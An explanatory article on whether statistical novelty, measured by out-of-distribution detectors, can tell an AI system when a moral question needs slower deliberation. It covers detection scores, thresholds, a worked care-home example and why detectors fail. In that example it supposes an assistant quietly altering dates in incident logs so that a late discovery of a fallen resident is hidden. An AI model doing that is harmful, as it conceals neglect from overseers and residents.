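# Statistical novelty and moral novelty as signals that an AI system should deliberate

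## Why unfamiliarity is used as a signal to think longer

Many AI systems can either answer a request directly from learned patterns (fast judgment) or reason through it more slowly, step by step, before answering or acting (deliberation). A system that can do both needs a trigger, a signal that switches it from fast judgment to deliberation. One long-standing candidate is unfamiliarity, which means the system deliberates when a case looks unlike anything it has encountered before.

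Unfamiliarity is an appealing signal to think longer about moral questions because a quick answer from habit can go badly wrong in a situation unlike those that formed the habit. A case can be unfamiliar in two senses. It is statistically novel if it is improbable under, or far from, a body of past cases. It is morally novel if it has a morally relevant feature, or combination of features, for which training did not shape the system's moral judgments. Engineers can measure statistical novelty, at least roughly. The signal's usefulness for moral questions depends on how well that measurement also identifies moral novelty.

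### Habit and attention

*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) takes the division between fast and slow thinking from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. His "system 1" is intuitive, imprecise and often unconscious, while his "system 2" handles problems too complex for system 1, such as a long piece of arithmetic. Some problems, such as driving, pass from system 2 to system 1 over time. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) explain the thinking behind their robot system AESOP by noting that people mostly drive on intuition. Drivers reason carefully about what to do only when something unusual startles them, and they often lift off the throttle first to give themselves time.

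Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, proposed that well-practised actions run from schemas, stored routines that start when the surroundings match their conditions. A supervisory attentional system can override these routines, and five kinds of task seem to need it: those that involve planning or decisions, involve troubleshooting, are ill-learned or novel, are ones people judge dangerous or technically difficult, or require overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation. Novelty and danger require supervision for different reasons. No suitable routine exists yet for a novel task, whereas one may exist for a dangerous task, but an error would be too serious to rely on the routine alone.

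Their paper also retells a slip that the psychologist James Reason recorded. A man who meant to fetch his car and leave for work noticed in the garage that he had put on Wellington boots and a gardening jacket. He had followed the wrong routine without being startled, because the scene fitted a routine he knew well.

### Why a system cannot deliberate on everything

Norman and Shallice held that judgments under deliberate control are generally better but slower. Forcing attention onto a normally automatic task also makes the performance less smooth. AI systems have versions of both drawbacks.

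The most obvious drawback of thinking longer is that it takes time and money. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, warns that extended thinking adds delay, and the company charges for the reasoning as output. In the guide's sample usage record, reasoning makes up 312 of 348 output tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes reasoning models that, on trivial problems, produce outputs tens or even hundreds of times longer than those of ordinary models, for a marginal gain.

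Longer reasoning can also make an answer worse. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off models' written reasoning after each step and made them answer. They found the first step at which a model answered correctly and compared that answer with the one it gave after reasoning to the end. Stopping at the first correct answer raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average across tests of reasoning about images and diagrams. Models reached a correct answer but ended with a wrong one about 24% of the time on free-form questions, compared with 11% on multiple-choice questions.

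Nobody can build the ideal stopping rule in that comparison, because it requires knowing the right answer beforehand. Probing a model at every step also gives it many chances to hit the answer by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky hits should be most common on multiple-choice questions, where they found less of the effect. That reply is fair, but they tested open research models, and the effect may differ in size in stronger ones.

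Cutting deliberation also has a drawback. *When2Think* (2026) describes training a model to choose between answering directly and reasoning first, based on estimated difficulty. It reports an "efficiency tax", meaning that saving computation reduces accuracy on hard problems.

### What a trigger does

An old principle in AI, rational metareasoning, covers this trade: compute only when the computation is worth its cost. A simple version fits on one line. Let *p* be the chance that deliberation would correct a wrong fast answer, *q* the chance that it would spoil a right one, *L* the loss from a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of deliberating. Deliberation pays when

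(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

A system rarely knows any of these quantities when a request arrives, so it needs a trigger that serves as a proxy for them. Unfamiliarity is a proxy for *p*. It gives no information about *L* by itself, which is roughly why Norman and Shallice listed danger separately.

Designers have tried many other proxies. Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, had a small, fast model play the video game Doom and consult a slower reasoning model only when triggered by one of five signals: the fast model was unsure for three decisions in a row, the player had hardly moved, recent commands had failed, the same command kept recurring, or the player had reached no new part of the map for 15 seconds. Bailo labels the last signal "novelty", but it occurs when the player finds nothing new, which is the reverse of the trigger discussed here.

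On recorded game situations, handing the fast model's least confident decisions to the reasoner gave accuracy 0.13 higher than handing over decisions at random, or 0.08 higher when the answer options were shuffled. The reasoning itself accounted for about half of the gain. No version of the system reached the exit in live play.

Companies that sell AI assistants have mostly used complexity to decide when a model should think longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit wishes. By autumn 2026 the company had left much of that choice to users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists thinking levels from Instant to Pro, with automatic extra thinking available as a setting in business accounts. Anthropic has Claude weigh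 the complexity of each request. None of these descriptions mentions unfamiliarity, although a model that has learned to judge complexity may well respond to it.

Some proposals for governing AI agents include novelty among the signals to think longer. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), slow thinking starts when a decision is consequential, novel or in tension with a relevant norm.

### An early statement of the problem for AI

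*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the difficulty of unfamiliar situations in terms that much later work shares. It starts with people who are flying an airplane or looking after children for the first time. They will make mistakes, and the important and often rare skill is to recognise their own ignorance instead of assuming that their old intuitions will carry over.

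Machine learning systems tend to be bad at recognising when a situation is unfamiliar. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, yet often reports high confidence in its errors. A cleaning robot might bring harsh materials from a factory floor into an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap the first time it encounters one. In each case the system performs poorly but wrongly rates its performance as good, so nothing prompts a person to check.

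Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted a system in unfamiliar conditions to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. They also considered what a system should do once it detects that it is out of distribution, meaning that its inputs are unlike those it learned from. It could consult a human, though it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time. It could fall back on a cautious course of action. A system that acts in the world could gather more information, for instance by moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room. Amodei and colleagues described how to respond as a mostly unexplored challenge. The responses they discussed there did not include reasoning for longer, which became practical once language models could work through a problem in writing.

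### How a detector raises the flag, and how it errs

Two invented requests to an AI assistant in a care home illustrate the remaining terms. First, the cook pastes in a lunch menu and asks for friendlier wording. The menu is in a rare dialect, with all the dishes on one line and slashes instead of spaces. Later, a deputy manager pastes in an incident log and asks the assistant to make the dates consistent. According to the log, a resident fell on 3 March and staff found her on 4 March. Changing the 4 to a 3 would make the dates match, but it would hide that staff found her too late.

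An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that scores how much an input differs from a body of past cases, called the reference distribution, and flags the input if the score is above a threshold that somebody has to choose. For the care home, the reference distribution might be last year's requests to the assistant, or something far larger, such as the text it was trained on. Many detectors compare requests using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images so that similar items lie close together. A request whose embedding lies far from those of all past requests gets a high score.

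The detector can raise a false alarm by flagging an input that did not need deliberation, or it can miss an input that did. Flagging the menu because of its dialect would be a false alarm, and letting the log through as routine clerical work would be a miss.

Moving the detector's threshold trades misses against false alarms. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 need deliberation, and at a certain threshold the detector flags 8 of those 10 along with 5% of the rest. It misses 2 requests and raises about 50 false alarms, so roughly six in seven flags are unwarranted. Even a fairly good detector raises many false alarms when so few requests need deliberation. A higher threshold would remove some of them but risk more misses.

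Because the threshold is a choice, researchers often compare detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on it. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random new item as more unusual than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three familiar items score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three new ones score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, the new item scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one new and one familiar item, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

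An AUROC score depends on which two groups the researcher compares. Bailo used AUROC to test whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. One model scored 0.89 overall but only 0.52, close to guessing, when he compared answers within the same kind of game situation, so its confidence mostly tracked which kinds of situation it handled badly. Similarly, an AUROC score for separating new items from familiar ones doesn't measure how often a novelty signal triggers needless deliberation or misses a request that needed it.

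### The argument in four premises

The case for using unfamiliarity as a trigger in moral matters can now be set out in full:

1. Fast judgment is reliable only on cases like those that shaped it.
2. A detector can tell when a case is unlike them.
3. The likeness that the detector measures is the likeness that matters morally.
4. Deliberation does better than fast judgment on the flagged cases.

The conclusion is that a system should deliberate when the detector raises a flag.

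Premises 1 and 2 are about engineering. The noisy speech recordings illustrate the claim that fast judgment fails on cases unlike those that shaped it. Experimenters can test that claim wherever they can mark answers right or wrong, and they can test a detector by mixing familiar and new items and computing its AUROC.

Premise 3 is an ethical claim. Even a detector that perfectly separated new requests from familiar ones would not settle whether it is true, because someone must first say what makes two requests morally alike. In the care home case, they must say whether dialect is morally relevant, and whether it is morally relevant that a changed date conceals a delay. AI work that doesn't address moral questions doesn't need this premise. For a speech recogniser, for example, noise in the recording is itself the likely source of error.

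Experiments can test whether longer reasoning yields more correct answers in mathematics. Testing whether it yields better moral answers also requires a standard for what counts as better, which experiments do not supply. The idea that unfamiliar problems call for longer reasoning has support in moral psychology. Greene's (2013) *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* suggests that reasoning may matter most for problems that gut reactions are poorly suited to.

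Because of the word "only", premise 1 implies that fast judgment is unreliable on unfamiliar cases, but not that it is reliable on all familiar ones. This is enough to justify deliberating on flagged cases. The savings come from handling every unflagged request with fast judgment alone, which also requires fast judgment to be reliable on familiar cases. It can fail on those too, as it did for the man in the gardening jacket, who made his mistake in his own garage.

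## What counts as a statistically new input, and how it is measured

The second premise of the argument is that a detector can identify cases unlike those that shaped a system's fast judgment. Cases can differ in several ways, and a score sensitive to one kind of difference may barely change in response to another. The score also depends on which past cases the detector uses for comparison. Those cases are much harder to choose for a language model than for the image classifiers on which researchers developed most of these methods.

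### Rare cases, changed appearances and new kinds of thing

The simplest definition of an unusual input is an improbable one. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as any input *x* whose probability density *p*(*x*), under a distribution that describes normal cases, is no higher than some threshold τ:

*p*(*x*) ≤ τ.

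An input can be improbable for different reasons, which Ruff and colleagues illustrate with cats. A LaPerm, a rare breed, is an outlier, meaning an unlikely draw from the distribution of cats. A dog is an anomaly in a narrower sense, because it comes from a different distribution. A newly created breed is a novelty, because the distribution of cats has changed. Analysts often discard outliers as noise, whereas they update the model for a novelty. Essentially the same methods find all three, so one cannot tell from a low probability alone which of them a detector has found.

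Research on classifiers also distinguishes changes in data by whether they alter the right answer. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes data as a joint distribution *P*(*X*, *Y*) of inputs *X* and labels *Y*, where the label is the right answer for an input. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines a covariate shift as a change in *P*(*X*), the distribution of inputs, that leaves *P*(*Y* | *X*), the probability of each label given the input, the same. For example, redrawing a photograph of a cat as a cartoon changes the input but not the label "cat".

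In a semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes that were absent from training, so *P*(*Y*) changes and *P*(*X*) changes with it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a model that can tell cats from dogs but receives a picture of an airplane, for which it has no correct label. Researchers call a new class "near" if it resembles the training classes and "far" if it does not. For a classifier of cats and trucks, dogs would be near and handwritten digits would be far.

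*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) applies the distinction to language. Moving from film reviews to book reviews changes the background vocabulary ("movie" becomes "book"), but "best" and "beautifully" still indicate praise. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift, because it fits none of the system's known categories.

Most detectors aim at semantic shift because, as Yang and colleagues explain, designers usually expect a good model to keep working when only appearances change. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proposes tests in which a detector should accept examples of known classes whose appearance has changed. But the designers of a medical image classifier may want it to refuse anything that departs from its training data. Yang and colleagues therefore define the detector's task more broadly,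 as finding the inputs to which a model cannot, or should not, extend what it has learned, so what counts as new depends partly on what the system is for.

Changes of appearance can also lower accuracy considerably. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put single-character typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, without changing the right answers. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of the open model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. A small OpenAI reasoning model, GPT-5-thinking-nano, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its written reasoning suggested it had noticed the typos.

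In the care home, the menu in a rare dialect is a covariate shift, because the cook still wants friendlier wording. A request to complete a resident's tax return might be a semantic shift. The formal definitions don't fit neatly with an assistant that writes free text, because it has no fixed list of labels. Somebody has to decide which differences between requests change what a good answer would be. The third premise is about that decision for moral questions.

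### Scores from probabilities

Papers differ on whether a high score means "familiar" or "unusual". Here, a higher score means more unusual. The oldest score is the negative log-likelihood, −log *p*(*x*). To compute it, an engineer uses the reference cases to train a generative model, which assigns probabilities to whole inputs, and then measures how improbable a new input is under that model.

Language models suit this method because they assign a probability to each word given the words before it. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of these terms, as Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set out:

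log *p*(*x*) = Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

Long texts score as improbable simply because they have more terms, so researchers usually average over the *T* words and report perplexity:

exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)).

If a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4. On average, each word was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely words.

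Features that all texts share can dominate the likelihood and hide the informative part. Ren and colleagues correct for this with a second, "background" model, which they train on randomly corrupted copies of the data so that it learns general statistics but little of the meaning. If its probability for the input is *p*₀(*x*), the score is

log *p*₀(*x*) − log *p*(*x*).

The background contributes about equally to both terms and cancels out. Another correction flags inputs that are too predictable as well as those that are too surprising. For example, a page that repeats one word a thousand times is highly predictable but not typical. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes this typicality score as |log *p*(*x*) − *H*|, where *H* is the average log-likelihood of familiar data held out from training.

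### Scores from a classifier's output

A classifier gives each known class *i* a raw score *f*ᵢ(*x*), called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*(*i* | *x*) = exp(*f*ᵢ(*x*)) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ(*x*)).

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these probabilities. An input is suspicious if even the best class gets a low one, so the score is

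1 − maxᵢ *p*(*i* | *x*).

A classifier's top probability shows how sure it is about which known class to choose. A single top probability is a poor guide to whether an input is new, since one classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Comparing top probabilities across inputs still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because the classifier tended to give real digits even higher ones.

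Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 10 and 5 give a top probability of 0.993, and so do logits of 5 and 0, although the total evidence is much weaker. The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps that information:

*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σᵢ exp(*f*ᵢ(*x*)/*T*),

where *T* here is a scaling constant, often 1. The energies in the two-class example are about −10 and −5, so the weakly supported input scores as more unusual. In a real case that Liu and colleagues show, a familiar picture and an unfamiliar photograph of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The energy score measures how much evidence the classifier finds for its known classes taken together.

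Researchers are still refining the energy score. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get larger logits on familiar data even when a particular input offers no stronger evidence for them, so its method subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

Likelihood and classifier confidence detect different kinds of novelty. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* tests both on English text, using perplexity from the language model GPT-2 and confidence from a classifier built on another model, RoBERTa. When the familiar texts were short film reviews and the new ones were reviews of businesses, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.987 and confidence had 0.575. When the new texts were news stories on topics absent from training, confidence did better, at 0.789 against 0.602 for perplexity.

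The classifier was slightly more accurate on the business reviews than on the film reviews (94.4% against 93.8%), so there was little reason for its confidence to be lower on them. Perplexity identified the business reviews very well as statistically new, but using it as a trigger would have led to deliberation on texts that fast judgment was already classifying well.

### Scores from distances

Distance scores work on embeddings. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the embedding *z* of an input from inside a classifier and measure its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class:

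min over *c* of (*z* − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ꜀).

Here μ꜀ is the average embedding of class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the training embeddings spread around their class averages in each direction. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input lies from the centre of the familiar cases, in units of that spread. Suppose past cases have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, with no correlation between them. An input 2 units from the average in the wide direction scores (2/2)² = 1, while one 2 units away in the narrow direction scores (2/0.5)² = 16.

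The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested embeddings for this and found that they did not fit. Their alternative needs no assumption about shape. It scales every embedding to length 1 and measures the distance from the new input to its *k*-th nearest stored case:

‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖.

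In one test, *k* was 50. The detector has to store an embedding of every past case, but modern search software can look through billions of them in milliseconds.

The fast detector in the robot system AESOP uses a simpler version. Sinha and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the new embedding and every stored one, and keep only the best match:

−maxᵢ (*z* · *z*ᵢ) / (‖*z*‖ ‖*z*ᵢ‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. An input's highest cosine similarity to any earlier input measures whether anything similar has come up before. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 × (1 − cosine similarity), so this score ranks inputs by novelty exactly as the nearest-neighbour distance does with *k* = 1.

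### Setting a threshold, with a worked example

Engineers usually use past cases to set the score above which an input is flagged. Sinha and colleagues remove one stored case at a time and score it against the rest, because each case would otherwise match itself perfectly. The threshold is the lowest value with at least a fraction α of these scores at or below it. α is often set to 0.95, which lets 95% of familiar cases pass.

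The main advantage of this procedure is that it needs no examples of new inputs. But it controls only how often the detector flags familiar ones. If next year's requests resemble last year's, a 95% threshold will flag about 5% of them. How many new requests the detector misses depends on the scores it gives them, and an engineer can estimate that only by testing it on some.

A two-dimensional example with invented positions illustrates the nearest-case method. Suppose the care home's detector has stored three past requests, with embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. Two requests then arrive, the incident log at (0.7, 0.714) and the dialect menu at (−0.6, 0.8).

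| Request | Similarity to (1, 0) | Similarity to (0.8, 0.6) | Similarity to (0.6, 0.8) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored (1, 0) | – | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Stored (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Stored (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| Incident log | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Dialect menu | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The stored requests have best matches of 0.80, 0.96 and 0.96. With so few cases, a 95% threshold must let all of them pass, so the detector flags anything below 0.80. It flags the menu, which scores 0.28, but passes the incident log, which scores about 0.99. Setting α to 0.6 would raise the cut-off to 0.96, and the detector would then flag (1, 0), an ordinary past request, but still pass the log.

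Every step of the calculation is correct, yet it misses the log, which needs thought, and wrongly flags the dialect menu. It misses the log because the log is more similar to the stored requests than they are to one another. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a good embedding model might place the dialect menu close to other menus. The example shows only that the method can measure similarity correctly and still select the wrong request.

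If the system stores the flagged menu, an identical one next week will score 1.00 and pass. Under Sun and colleagues' rule with *k* = 50, the system would have to store about fifty similar menus before another one passed.

### How current methods score text

A language model that writes summaries or answers questions does not choose from a short list of classes, so maximum softmax probability and energy do not apply directly. Current methods for text mostly use perplexity, embeddings or the model's internal activity.

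A language model produces one embedding for each token, and a common method averages these embeddings before measuring the Mahalanobis distance. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging can erase the difference between familiar and new texts. If each familiar text has token embeddings at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each new text has them at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both average to (0, 0). The paper's method learns which tokens to weight more heavily, so that a few informative ones can determine the score.

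The test used a summarising model trained on BBC news articles, with four other collections of text as the unfamiliar cases. The table gives AUROC for two of the collections and the average over all four. The perplexity and entropy scores come from the summaries the model wrote, while the others come from embeddings of the input. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

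| Score | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Reddit posts | Average of four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Entropy | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| AP-OOD | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With every score, Reddit posts, which differ from BBC news in form and tone, were easier to detect as unfamiliar than news articles from other publishers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar articles, the Mahalanobis score also accepted 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 13% for AP-OOD. The improvement is large, but the model tested had one narrow task and a known training set.

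Suresh and colleagues score a prompt from the model's internal activity, before it starts to answer. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes each internal state *x* as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An unfamiliar prompt should be hard to reconstruct from the dictionary, or should need many rarely used features. Their score adds the two signs together:

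‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / *s* + Σᵢ *z*ᵢ log((1 − *p*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ).

The reconstruction is *x̂*, and *s* is the typical reconstruction error on familiar data. Each feature *i* has a strength *z*ᵢ in the current prompt and was active in a fraction *p*ᵢ of the familiar examples. A feature active in half of those examples adds nothing to the score, while one active in 1% adds about 4.6 times its strength. Suresh and colleagues also call this an energy score, but it is a different measure from the energy score for classifiers. It requires access to the model's internals. Suresh and colleagues did not have that access for OpenAI's models, and a care home renting an assistant would not have it either.

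Nearly all these scores measure a proxy for novelty. Li and colleagues argue that confidence scores measure uncertainty about an input's label and distance scores measure how unusual its features are, and that neither is the same as whether the input comes from a different distribution.

### Which past cases a language model should be compared with

The obvious reference distribution for an image classifier is its training set of labelled pictures, which researchers can usually inspect. A large language model has no such obvious reference distribution, since it first learns from a vast collection of pretraining text that most leading developers do not disclose.

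Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what would be truly out of distribution for such a model. For one experiment, they trained a small model from scratch on simple children's stories without typos, so that typos were certain to be new to it. Misspelling every word made it activate nearly 30% more internal features. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, describes checking its unusual images against the training data of open models, which nobody outside the company can do for a closed model. It estimates with 95% confidence that the overlap in meaning is no more than 5% for at least 90% of those open models.

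Besides the pretraining text, the reference could be the examples a developer later uses to train the model's conduct, including its safety training, or the past traffic of one deployment. A request can be similar to one of these references and new relative to another. If somebody at the care home asked how to make a bomb, the request would closely resemble safety-training examples but nothing in the home's traffic. The home's weekly rota, full of its own abbreviations, resembles past traffic but may resemble nothing in the pretraining text or the later training examples.

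Researchers generally choose a reference they can obtain. For the larger Llama model, Suresh and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder trained on chat logs, so their score measures distance from ordinary chatbot conversations rather than from Llama's pretraining text. The safety filter in *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses about 40,000 harmless prompts as its reference. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that compares a text's likelihood under a pretrained model with its likelihood under the same model after fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data. The pretrained model serves as the background model, and the fine-tuning data is in effect the reference.

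The argument for the trigger gives a reason to use the training data as the reference, because its first premise concerns the cases that shaped the system's fast judgment. Past traffic did not shape that judgment unless the developer later trained on it. A detector that compares requests with the care home's traffic therefore measures what is new to the home, which may be a poor guide to what is new to the model.

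Past traffic can still be useful if somebody has checked how well the system handled it. Sinha and colleagues allow their reference set to come from training or earlier deployment, but they assume that the robot was safe and reliable in every stored observation, so similarity to the set is evidence that the robot can cope. A record of last year's requests provides no such evidence if nobody reviewed the answers. If the assistant quietly altered dates in ten earlier incident logs, the eleventh will look familiar even though the assistant mishandled the first ten.

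The choice also depends on context. Ruff and colleagues point out that a mean daily temperature below freezing is an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in Antarctica, so the relevant distribution is *p*(*x* | *t*), the probability of *x* given its context *t*. Similarly, a question about sedative doses may be routine from the home's nurse and very odd from its cook, but a detector that stores only the wording of requests cannot tell the two apart.

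Finally, the right answer to a request can change while the request stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists task rules, tools and safety policies among the things that can differ between a language model's training and its use. Suppose the care home adopts a rule that nobody may edit an incident log after signing it. The right answer to the deputy manager's request to make the dates consistent changes, but the request's wording, embedding and distance from every stored request stay the same.

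## Why detectors miss statistical novelty itself

Choosing a reference distribution is hard for a language model, but detectors also fail where that choice is easy. An image classifier has a known training set, and a person can usually see at once that a picture shows something new, yet standard detection scores often fail to separate new pictures from familiar ones. This puts premise 2 in doubt before any moral question arises.

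### Dogs that look like cats

Most detectors for images score pictures using a classifier trained only on the familiar classes. Li and colleagues tested this approach by training a small network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The network labelled about 95% of new pictures from those three classes correctly. They then gave it pictures of dogs and scored every picture by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest familiar class. This score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

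The network had learned features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks. Fur and ears would be enough for that, and dogs have both. The training data did not require features that separate cats from dogs, so the dogs' embeddings fell almost entirely among the cats'. A better distance formula could not have helped much, because the embeddings contained little information about how the two animals differ.

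Scores based on label uncertainty go wrong in two ways. First, a new input can get a confident label. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Second, a familiar input can be ambiguous. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes, show several objects, so more than one label is right. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to distinguish these photographs from pictures of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

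Larger models also had this problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 of them on three collections of new images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the top-probability score also accepted 66.5% of the new ones on average.

### Choosing the right features with hindsight

A detector can fail because the embedding lacks the information needed to tell new inputs from familiar ones, or because the score makes poor use of that information. To separate the two causes, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and new images. Real detectors can't be trained this way because their designers don't know what the new inputs will be. Even the oracle, using embeddings from four ImageNet models, could not fully separate familiar images from new ones in the hardest collections.

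Li and colleagues treat the oracle's error as the minimum for any detector that uses the same embeddings. That is slightly too strong, because their oracle could draw only a flat boundary through the embedding space, and a curved one might do better. Still, the real detectors, which had no examples of the new images, did worse than the oracle.

Much of the gap came from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues expressed the embeddings in terms of their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and kept the number of components that worked best for the new images being tested. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average.

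An engineer cannot choose the components in advance, because those that were best at detecting one collection of new images made the detector worse at finding others. For example, tuning the care home's detector to notice unusual languages might make it less sensitive to unusual tasks.

### Larger models, ensembles and practice outliers

Li and colleagues found that when the new classes resemble the old ones, the problem fades very slowly as models grow, even though larger models learn more features. Even for the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on such classes was above 5%.

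Some models were much better at recognising pictures outside their thousand classes than their accuracy would predict, because they had already learned from similar pictures. Their earlier training had included the larger image collection from which the "new" pictures came. A trigger for deliberation needs to work on inputs unlike those the system has trained on.

Another approach measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. For example, developers can train several models separately, as an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. They demonstrated this with a related method, which keeps a range of plausible settings for a classifier's last layer. Their classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks got worse at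 detecting new classes as its training set grew.

In outlier exposure, engineers collect practice outliers and train the classifier to be uncertain about them. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved the detection of new classes on most datasets, though not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Using outlier exposure to improve a system's trigger for deliberation could therefore worsen the fast judgments the system relies on when it doesn't deliberate.

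Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The classifier rejected bottles and cans well because they resemble cups, but it did not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.

### When unfamiliar images look more probable

Generative models can miss novel inputs, even though they seem better suited to the task because they estimate how probable an input is instead of which label fits. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 and then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection. The model assigned a higher probability to the house numbers than to the animals and vehicles it had been trained on.

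Bits per dimension is roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value in a picture, so a lower figure means a more probable picture. A model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on pictures of house numbers, so it assigned the unfamiliar pictures a higher probability. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five separately trained models did not remove it. A model trained on house numbers, as expected, did not assign a higher probability to CIFAR-10 images.

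Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers in SVHN vary less around those averages, and the model assigns high density near the middle. Making pictures greyer, which moves every pixel towards the middle, raised their likelihood. Images of a single colour were the most probable, at 0.59 bits.

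Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) propose a second explanation in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, which is that the most probable inputs need not be typical. If each digit in a long string of ones and zeros has a 75% chance of being a one, the single most probable string is all ones, yet almost every string that actually occurs contains about a quarter zeros. Images of house numbers might likewise have high density but almost no chance of occurring.

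Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, find this explanation implausible. It assumes that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 could produce an image of a house number, though very rarely, but they would not expect one even in infinitely many draws. They instead attribute the detection failures to errors in the models, and show that very small errors are enough to cause them.

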